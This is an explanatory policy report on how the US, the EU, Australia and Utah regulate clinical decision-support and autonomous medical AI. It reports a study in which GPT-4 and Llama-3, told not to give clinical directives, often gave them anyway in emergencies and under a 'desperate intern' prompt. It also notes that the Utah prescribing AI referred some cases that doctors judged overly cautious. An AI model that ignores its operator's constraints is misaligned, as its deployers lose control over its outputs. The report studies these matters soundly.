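Under separate policies, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk health apps, even if they count as devices. In 2017 it also proposed enforcement discretion for patient-facing decision support that met the other criteria. The 2019 draft narrowed this to non-serious conditions. Under that draft, the FDA would still have overseen, for example, software that advises caregivers when to take a child with cystic fibrosis to the emergency room. Neither final version includes such a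 policy, and Covington notes that the 2026 guidance has no new answers for makers of health chatbots and symptom checkers.

### Too strict in 2022, too loose in 2026

Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019, argued in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that the 2022 guidance departed from the purpose of the Act. He thought Congress wanted the agency to judge software by how it presents its analysis, not by how clinicians might use it. If the FDA treats a program as a device because it is so capable that doctors will probably accept its conclusions, he argued, makers have a reason to leave out useful features. He was especially concerned about electronic medical records, where AI could combine information from many sources. He warned that adding one new function might turn an entire record system into a device.

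That last fear looks exaggerated, because the current guidance allows one product to contain both device and non-device functions. The broader argument is also only partly convincing. The Act's test includes whether the maker intends the professional to rely primarily on a recommendation, so the FDA has good reason to consider automation bias. The 2022 rule against single answers had weaker support, which Covington traces to the plural "recommendations" in the Act. That wording is a poor reason to require a list when only one treatment makes sense.

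Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, objected to the 2022 guidance's focus on how "self-confident" software sounded. He told MedTech Dive that the FDA was trying to distinguish software that states a diagnosis from software that calls it probable. He considered the new interpretation "far from what Congress provided" and was appalled that the agency had finalised it without another round of public comment. An industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind the guidance, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things New FDA Updates Flip Expectations for the Med Tech Industry*. The FDA again did not ask for comments before it loosened the rules in January 2026.

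A rule about the form of an output can also make software less useful without making it safer. *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, contends that developers remove time-sensitive alerts and avoid giving exact probabilities so that their software won't be classified as a medical device. A doctor who sees "elevated risk" instead of "38 percent" has less to check, even though the vaguer output looks more like advice.

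Other critics think the FDA now leaves too much unregulated. Goodman and Morgan (2026) warn in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that many generative AI tools could reach clinics without the agency approval they probably needed under the earlier policy. They add that explainable outputs are not enough, because researchers still need to find out how much information helps a doctor and how much buries the important details. Craven reports in *Gottlieb* (2025) that Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School wants the FDA to oversee every AI tool used in delivering care.

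The FDA's examples indicate that software making recommendations for time-critical decisions still counts as a device after the 2026 change. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, reads the change more broadly in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, where he suggests that software giving even fairly specific recommendations for acutely ill patients may no longer count as a device. He also worries that doctors who grow up with such software may lose skills, a concern that applies to both exempt and regulated products.

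The independent-review criterion is harder to apply to generative AI. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 article on legal liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues that language models cannot meet it. A model's explanation of its answer is another output and may not reflect how it reached the answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. This argument is strongest if the "basis" of a recommendation means the model's internal computation. If it means the clinical evidence, a doctor can sometimes check the patient's data against a guideline without knowing how the model works, though a fluent explanation makes it tempting to skip that check. The FDA mentions AI only as one of several methods that a maker might describe to users.

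### When the stated role and the actual role diverge

All four criteria concern what the maker intends, so wording can determine a product's legal status. The FDA's guidance on wellness products, which it revised on the same day in January 2026, is an example. The agency had earlier warned the company WHOOP that estimating blood pressure with a wearable was inherently a medical use. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that, under the revision, such an estimate can count as wellness if the maker intends it only for that purpose and meets several other conditions. The product may suggest that a user see a professional but may not call the reading abnormal, though a high number may alarm the user either way.

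The same question arises with ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service that tailors answers to users' medical records and wearable data. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use already includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care, and that the FDA should treat it as a device. Their argument depends on whether regulators should infer a product's purpose from what it predictably does for users, even if the maker describes it differently.

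Hospital software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows a different gap. Epic Systems, which makes electronic medical records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score, and a high score can trigger an alert. Its formal role is limited, since a clinician examines the patient and decides what to do.

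Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model independently in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model identified only 33 percent of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Results differed at other hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83.

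As with IMDRF's prediabetes program, clinicians can dismiss the model's false alerts but get no alert for the cases it misses. They may still recognise sepsis independently, but might also be reassured by the lack of an alert. The first model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some alerts may have reflected the clinician's own suspicion.

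The FDA finalised its 2022 guidance after scrutiny of Epic's sepsis tool, according to Healthcare Dive. Under the current version of the guidance, software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm counts as a device because it gives a specific output for a time-critical decision. Epic released a second model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first model.

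In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first model on the same patients. But when they set the threshold to catch 60 percent of cases, 74 to 87 percent of the encounters it flagged did not involve sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

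The 60 percent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis during the first hour without an available blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable in that situation. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they are counted as cases without a usable warning, the model would have given advance warning in about 42 percent of cases there. The score needed to catch 60 percent of the included cases also varied, from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A hospital's choice of threshold therefore affects how many errors clinicians face and how many cases pass without an alert, but it doesn't change the maker's description of the product's role.

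### General models have no fixed role

A sepsis model performs one task, but a general language model can list treatment options in one answer and tell the user to give a specific treatment in the next. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep such models to what the FDA counts as advice.

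The researchers used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 in five settings: cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. They instructed each model to support health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement, and not to give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked about preventive care, followed by an emergency such as cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each type of request. They also repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance added to the instructions.

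| Request | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with FDA examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with FDA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The percentages are the share of final responses that resembled a device's output, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment. Both models followed the rules on routine questions but often broke them in emergencies, when the FDA considers independent review least likely. The FDA's own examples did not change the overall emergency results. Llama-3 also gave some device-like answers about preventive care, but quickly replaced them with a refusal.

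The study provides little evidence of how often today's models would produce device-like output. It tested two older models on a few invented scenarios, with only two ways of instructing them, and did not test them in a clinic. It also measured whether the output resembled a device's, not whether it was dangerous. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although their table of selected answers includes aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and it is not a standard treatment for either.

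Other directives in the study were plainly useful. GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and a bystander can do both. A model that only listed options neutrally would have complied better with the FDA's criteria but might have delayed the patient's treatment. The criteria were written for professionals, and Weissman and colleagues note that the FDA has no category for decision support aimed at bystanders. They suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise general decision support without tying it to a single medical use, but acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess the safety of something so broad.

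The FDA has begun to consider such products separately. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it proposed assessing generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). That would bring back a two-factor approach much like the IMDRF grid that the agency dropped in 2022. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The Chamber supports the two factors but wants the FDA to apply them only to software that already meets the legal definition of a device, which would keep the yes-or-no test in the Cures Act as the first step.

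## How European law classes software by the decisions it feeds

A US maker of decision-support software first needs to know whether its product is a medical device. In the European Union it usually is, so more depends on the product's class. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) covers software that its maker intends to process, analyse or create medical information for the benefit of individual patients, but not simple record searches, medical atlases or generic treatment pathways. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption like the one in the Cures Act for advice that a health professional can review independently.

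### Four classes and an outside assessor

The Regulation has four classes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the Regulation, describes class I as low risk, IIa as low to medium, IIb as medium to high and III as high. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Classification of medical devices* explains that manufacturers determine the class themselves by comparing a product's intended purpose with 22 rules in an annex.

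The most important boundary is between classes I and IIa. The maker of ordinary class I software checks its own product, declares that it complies and starts selling it. From class IIa upwards, the maker first needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

| Class | Assessment before sale | Safety reports after sale |
|---|---|---|
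| I | The maker certifies its own product | When necessary |
| IIa | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and checks the technical files of sample products | At least every two years |
| IIb | The same, with a larger sample | Every year |
| III | A notified body checks each product's file, and the maker usually needs a clinical investigation | Every year |

COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, notes in its 2026 position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the general safety and performance requirements apply to every class. A class I maker therefore has to meet them, but nobody outside the company verifies this before sale.

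Outside assessment takes time and money. The Commission says there were very few notified bodies when the Regulation took effect in 2021, which created bottlenecks. By December 2025 there were 51. About 90 percent of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized. In its own evaluation, the Commission concluded that the rules had made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost.

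### Rule 11 step by step

Rule 11 is the classification rule for software. The consultancy Johner Institute quotes its central provisions. Together with the general instructions for applying the rules, they work roughly like this:

1. Software that drives or influences a piece of hardware takes the hardware's class. Software that steers a surgical robot, for example, is in the robot's class.
2. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or therapy is in class IIa.
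3. It moves up to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
4. Software that monitors physiological processes is in IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
5. All other software is in class I.

If several provisions apply, the highest class counts.

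The third step depends only on the harm a decision could cause, not on how strongly the software shapes that decision. For example, one of IMDRF's two programs for skin lesions identifies a lesion as malignant or benign, and the other only tracks its growth. Doctors use information from both to decide what to do about a possible melanoma, and a wrong decision can be fatal. On a literal reading, both programs are therefore in class III, although IMDRF put them in different categories.

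The rule also covers any decision that "may cause" the harm, however unlikely. Of the factors in expected harm, the software's class therefore depends on severity but not on the error rate or the catch rate. Under this wording, a maker can't lower the class by showing that doctors catch most of the program's mistakes.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission's evaluation found that this had sometimes led to "unnecessary up-classification", particularly where software contributes only indirectly to a clinical decision.

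### How the guidance brings directness back

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of the member states, softened the rule through its guidance. It first published the document in October 2019, and a revision followed in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). An annex translates IMDRF's grid into European classes:

| State of the condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
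|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Six of the nine cells are in class IIa, two are in class IIb, one is in class III and none is in class I. IMDRF's Category IV corresponds to class III, Category III to class IIb, and Categories I and II to class IIa.

Under the table, directness again affects how the skin programs are classed. The one that gives a diagnosis is in class III, and the one that tracks growth is in IIb. The table makes an even bigger difference to the mealtime insulin calculator. A strict reader of Rule 11 could put the calculator in class III because an insulin overdose can kill, but the table puts it in IIa, based on IMDRF's view that it drives care for a serious condition. The guidance is not binding, though, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Regulation means.

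The table also affects how makers describe their products. Of the six possible steps towards "inform", two for each state of the condition, only three lower the product's class. These are both steps for critical conditions and the step from "treat or diagnose" to "drive" for serious ones. A notified body must still assess the product in all six cases.

For most software, then, makers gain little by understating what the product does, which should make their descriptions more accurate. They also gain little by designing it to leave more of the decision to a clinician. The incentive to understate is stronger for software used in critical conditions. A stroke program in class III would drop to IIb if its maker described it as an aid to diagnosis, even if doctors used it in the same way.

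Very little software seems to have ended up in class III, the highest risk class. COCIR counted only three class III software products in the EU's device database in April 2026. All three are used to program implanted nerve stimulators, and they are in class III because of that hardware. The count is not conclusive, since makers did not yet have to register their products in the database. It could mean that hardly any software belongs in class III because of the decisions it feeds, or that makers describe their products so as to avoid that class.

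### The Commission's new Rule 11

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the Regulation and replace Rule 11. According to RAPS, a Commission official said the aim was to match classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid unnecessarily high ones.

The new text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025). It covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. Such software would be in class I unless the output is intended for a disease or condition in one of these circumstances:

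- **Class III:** "in a critical situation with a risk of causing death" or an irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** in a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or "to drive clinical management in a critical situation".
- **Class IIa:** "in a non-serious situation", when the software drives care in a serious one, or "to inform clinical management in a critical or serious situation".

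This would write IMDRF's distinction between driving and informing care into binding EU law. It would also make most of the guidance table law, because seven of the nine cells would keep their present class. The class is uncertain for the other two, which cover software that drives or informs care in a non-serious situation.

Suppose an app uses pollen data and a patient's symptom diary to suggest when to take an antihistamine for hay fever. The app drives care for a condition that is not serious.

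| Rule | Why the app is in this class | Class | Notified body needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 11 | It provides information for a decision about therapy | IIa | Yes |
| New Rule 11, broad reading | Its output is for a non-serious situation | IIa | Yes |
| New Rule 11, narrow reading | It only drives care in a non-serious situation, which no exception covers | I | No |

Lawyers disagree about whether the amendment would move much software to lower classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) lists software among the products that would move down, and gives no longer needing notified-body assessment as the main benefit for products that do. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the amendment largely confirms that almost all medical software belongs at least in class IIa. Gleiss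 Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* describes the switch to class I as a fundamental change, but warns that the phrase about non-serious situations could leave hardly any software in that class. COCIR thinks class I "appears not possible" under the new wording.

The narrow reading fits the structure of the rule better. If "in a critical situation" covered all software for critical conditions, all of it would be in class III, because the highest applicable class counts. The separate provisions for software that drives or informs care in critical situations would then have no effect. To avoid that, "in a critical situation" must cover only software that treats or diagnoses. The phrase "in a non-serious situation" should then have the same limit, which would leave the hay fever app in class I. But the proposed rule never uses the words "treat or diagnose", and a cautious notified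 body could read the phrase about non-serious situations literally. Parliament and the Council could end the dispute by adding those words.

Some of the disagreement may also come from comparing the new rule with different baselines. The new rule would put a lot of indirect software in a lower class than the literal wording of the current rule does, and the program that tracks skin lesions could go from class III to IIb. It would change very little compared with the guidance, which already puts that program in IIb.

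Another wording change could even raise some classes. Under the current rule, the harm has to come from a decision based on the software's information. COCIR points out that the "risk of causing" harm in the new text could refer to the output, the disease, the surrounding situation or the whole chain of use. For example, a program might recommend skin creams to cancer patients with a rash from chemotherapy. A poor choice of cream is unlikely to kill anyone, so the program is in IIa today. If an assessor considered the cancer instead of the rash, the program would count as driving care in a critical situation and move up to IIb.

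The proposal would also reduce the duties of companies whose software stays in class IIa. Gleiss Lutz explains that makers of class IIa products would update their safety reports only when necessary instead of every two years. Certificates, which now last at most five years, could be valid indefinitely, with periodic reviews. Notified bodies could audit makers with a good record every 24 months instead of every 12. Because most cells of the guidance table are in class IIa, these changes could affect more software than the new classification rule would.

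### Makers want oversight to count

COCIR supports revising Rule 11 but wants to drop the words "inform" and "drive". It objects that manufacturers can write "informing clinical management" into the intended purpose regardless of what the software does, and that whether a product stays in class I would depend on that wording.

The first half of this objection is sound, but the second does not follow from the Commission's text. Whether software "drives" or "informs" care would affect its class only for critical conditions, where the first is IIb and the second IIa, and not for serious or non-serious ones. On the narrow reading, the boundary of class I would instead separate software that treats or diagnoses a non-serious condition from software that drives or informs its care, and that boundary is open to the same kind of strategic wording.

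COCIR would replace the distinction with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output:

| Oversight by a health professional | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | III | IIb | I |
| Yes | IIa | IIa | I |

This comes closer to measuring directness than either version of Rule 11 does. Software that helps doctors detect a stroke on brain scans would be in IIa, two classes lower than in the guidance table. An insulin calculator for patients would move up from IIa to IIb unless a professional oversaw it. COCIR argues that authorities can check such oversight in practice, for instance by asking whether a professional reviews the output and can reject it before anyone acts on it.

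But COCIR's definition of oversight also includes doctors who monitor the software's performance over time, for example on a dashboard, instead of confirming individual outputs. If a doctor notices after a month that a program has become less accurate, its errors have already reached patients. For a critical condition, this kind of monitoring could lower the class from III to IIa. Makers could also influence this test through wording, because it depends on the oversight they intend. COCIR wants oversight to be "real and effective", but its proposed legal text does not include that condition or a minimum rate for catching errors.

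The association would prefer a version without class III, with software for critical or serious conditions in class IIa if there is oversight and class IIb if there isn't. This is partly because class III generally requires a clinical investigation, while tests on past cases may provide stronger evidence for diagnostic software. Such tests can measure how often a program is wrong across many patients, but not how often doctors notice its mistakes during their normal work, which is the most important evidence for a rule based on oversight.

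### Parliament, the Council and the testing bodies

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its general approach on 8 December. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text, and makers must follow the current Rule 11 until a new law applies.

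Industry has been broadly positive about the reform. In July, Pharma Deutschland's *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026) welcomed many improvements in the committee's draft report. The organisations that test products are more critical. In the same month, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, objected in its press release *Medizinprodukte* to fewer controls and the near-abolition of unannounced audits. The Commission's text would limit such audits to cases where safety data raise concerns or an authority requests one.

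On the day of the committee's vote, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the EU AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It saw some progress in the Council's position but repeated its warning about safety gaps. TÜV-Verband would reward makers with proven quality and safety through less testing and lower costs, rather than lower the requirements for everyone.

Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome, since COCIR's members pay for assessments and some of TÜV-Verband's members sell them. The testing bodies' proposal would at least tie lighter checks to a maker's record, but a good record doesn't necessarily mean clinicians will catch a new product's errors.

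### Australia's distinction between diagnosing and informing a professional

Australia has made a similar distinction since February 2021, in binding regulations that the Therapeutic Goods Administration enforces. Software that itself diagnoses or screens for a disease is in class III if the disease could lead to death or severe deterioration without urgent treatment, class IIb if the disease is serious, and class IIa otherwise. Software that only provides information to a health professional who makes the diagnosis is one class lower: IIb, IIa or I. The rules for software that recommends treatment make the same distinction between advising a patient directly and advising a professional. A hay fever program that recommends treatment would therefore be in class IIa if it advised patients and class I if it advised their doctors.

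## Medical software that acts without a clinician

In the United States, Europe and Australia, makers of medical software can often lighten their regulatory obligations by leaving the final decision to a health professional. A few have instead asked to sell software that doesn't need a professional to approve its output. Because no professional corrects its mistakes, the FDA has required evidence of how such software performs on its own.

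### An eye test with two possible results

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so patients need regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen them in ordinary clinics. Staff photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images, which no clinician has to interpret. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, if the image quality is sufficient, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and directs the clinic to refer the patient to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends another screening in 12 months.

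The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, none with a history of retinopathy. The people operating the system had standardised training beforehand. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin then judged the same patients from wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the software's. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* gives the results:

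| Measure | Required | Reached | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients it detects) | More than 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it clears) | More than 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software could use the images of 96.1 percent of patients. Its measured sensitivity was just above the 85 percent target, but the confidence interval extends below the target, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat under 85 percent.

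If 240 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, about the share in the trial, the software will miss about 31 of them and wrongly refer about 71 patients who don't have it. A specialist will examine the 71, but the 31 missed patients aren't due to be checked again for a year. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for the next screening to find it in time. However, "more than mild" disease also includes swelling at the centre of the retina, which can already threaten sight.

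The authorisation is narrow. A later FDA clearance limits use to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one named camera, according to Innolitics (2021), a medical-software consultancy. When the maker wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, with FDA advice on the design, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Competitors also test their products without a reviewer. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three such studies of one rival, with more than 1,200 patients in all.

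The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* places the test in class II, the middle of three US risk classes, even though the test is autonomous. Makers of class II devices must meet special requirements for their type of device.

The maker also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use the test. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes sense here because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the software's mistakes. It also gives the maker a financial reason to prevent them.

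### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Automated insulin delivery goes further because the software itself adjusts the treatment, using readings that a sensor under the skin takes every few minutes. The FDA approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016.

Tandem's Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised in December 2019, forecasts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops the background insulin if the forecast is low and raises it if the forecast is high. It can also deliver 60 percent of the correction dose it calculates, at most once an hour. The patient still enters the carbohydrates before a meal. In a six-month trial with 168 people, Control-IQ users increased their share of time in the target glucose range from 61 to 71 percent. A comparison group with a sensor and a pump but no automatic control stayed at 59 percent.

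The system limits the harm from a wrong dose in several ways. Each adjustment is small, and a new reading soon shows whether glucose is moving as expected. An alarm sounds if the software predicts low glucose that it cannot prevent by holding back insulin. If the pump loses contact with the sensor for about 20 minutes, it returns to a background insulin rate that the patient and doctor set in advance.

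These safeguards are weaker if the sensor is wrong. If it reads too high, the pump delivers too much insulin, and the next reading from the same sensor may still look normal. The problem would then show up only in a separate measurement, such as a finger-prick test, or in the patient's symptoms. Frequent measurement therefore makes many errors reversible, but it is not an independent check on all of them.

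### The same property, graded for payment

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing. In 2022 it added a taxonomy for services that involve AI. The AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* defines the taxonomy's three categories, and its *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divides the third into levels.

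| Category | What the software does | What the professional does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing them | Interprets the data |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures something in a clinically meaningful way | Interprets the result |
| Autonomous, level I | Draws a conclusion and offers a diagnosis or treatment options | Must act to carry them out |
| Autonomous, level II | Initiates a diagnosis or treatment, with an alert and a chance to override | Can override, and may have to act |
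| Autonomous, level III | Draws a conclusion and initiates treatment | Must take the initiative to contest it |

The levels mostly describe what happens if the doctor does nothing. At level I the patient's care does not change, and at level III the treatment goes ahead. The retinal test seems to fit level I, since someone at the clinic still has to make the referral. An automated insulin pump fits level III. The term "autonomous" is therefore broader here than on IMDRF's 2025 scale, where level I would count as non-autonomous.

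The American Medical Association's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* explains that the classification depends on the work the software does for the professional. A higher level does not require better evidence. The AI codes added for 2025, for tasks such as measuring electrocardiograms and analysing chest images, were all augmentative. A 2026 revision clarified the definitions but kept the structure, according to the association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

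### Utah's prescription renewals

The retinal test and the insulin pumps had to satisfy the FDA before sale. Utah is instead gathering much of its evidence on an AI prescriber while patients use it. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme that suspends particular rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors, and the AI prescribing service started in January 2026.

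The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, describes how the software renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle of their current medicine. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complex cases to a doctor.

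Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by its own scientists. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Neither figure measures how well the software judges whether a patient should stay on a drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic regards its service as medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the newspaper whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

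### Reducing review as results accumulate

Under the original agreement, doctors' review would shrink in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 percent of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The largest change in directness comes between phases 1 and 2. Doctors still read every case in phase 2, but from then on their review cannot stop a wrong renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. It can still limit the harm, because a doctor who finds an error may reach the patient before they have taken many of the pills. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor in every phase.

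A first phase of 250 patients is short for a list of about 190 drugs, because it averages little more than one patient per drug. Utah has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves.

If reviewers find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 120 in 10,000, using the standard approximation of three divided by the number of cases. Another 1,000 cases without a dangerous renewal would lower that limit to about 0.24 percent. Both calculations assume that the reviewers would have noticed every dangerous renewal.

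The agreement sets no numerical pass mark. It lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the software, but that rate is also high when doctors approve everything without looking closely. The reviewers in phase 1 are Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good figures to advance. Adding deliberate errors to the cases they review would show how closely they look.

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors accepted 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the others. Doctors considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious.

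A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the renewals the software recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This figure is biased in the software's favor, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

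At these rates, the software would recommend renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would have held back about 65 of them, including about 22 that the second doctor would not have accepted either. Without review before dispensing, all 65 would go to the pharmacy. The doctors judged the cases from the information the software had collected, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about.

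The possible harm from these disagreements seems limited so far. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The pilot was still in phase 1 in August, so these results provide little evidence about how safe renewals are without a doctor's prior approval.

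### The physicians' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and it argued that every refill requires reassessing the dose, side effects and drug interactions. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' health has often changed after six months. Blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians also opposes letting AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time.

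The state replied that ordinary renewals are often less careful than this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that covering clinicians often work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. Patients who cannot get a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need. These comparisons are fair for a pilot that mostly replaces hurried approvals. But the office conceded that a patient's medical history matters most in chronic disease, which is the area where Doctronic works.

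The memorandum also proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video visit with a doctor, though it could still serve those who declined. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file. The state has also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The pilot's rules therefore now depend on how dangerous a drug is and how much review the software has had.

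Responsibility for errors is less clear than with the retinal test. The office wanted Doctronic to delete a term of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the office now requires companies in its prescription pilots to carry malpractice insurance. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but under the original agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being named as the prescriber on the software's renewals. The name therefore offers little assurance that the doctor has checked anything. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not yet settled whether the company bears the responsibility a doctor normally would.

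### From renewing drugs to managing disease

Utah has already approved pilots that go beyond renewals. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that they include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The acne software may diagnose only mild cases and treat them only with approved creams and other topical medicines. Starting a treatment is a bigger step than continuing one, so the state chose a condition in which mistakes do less harm.

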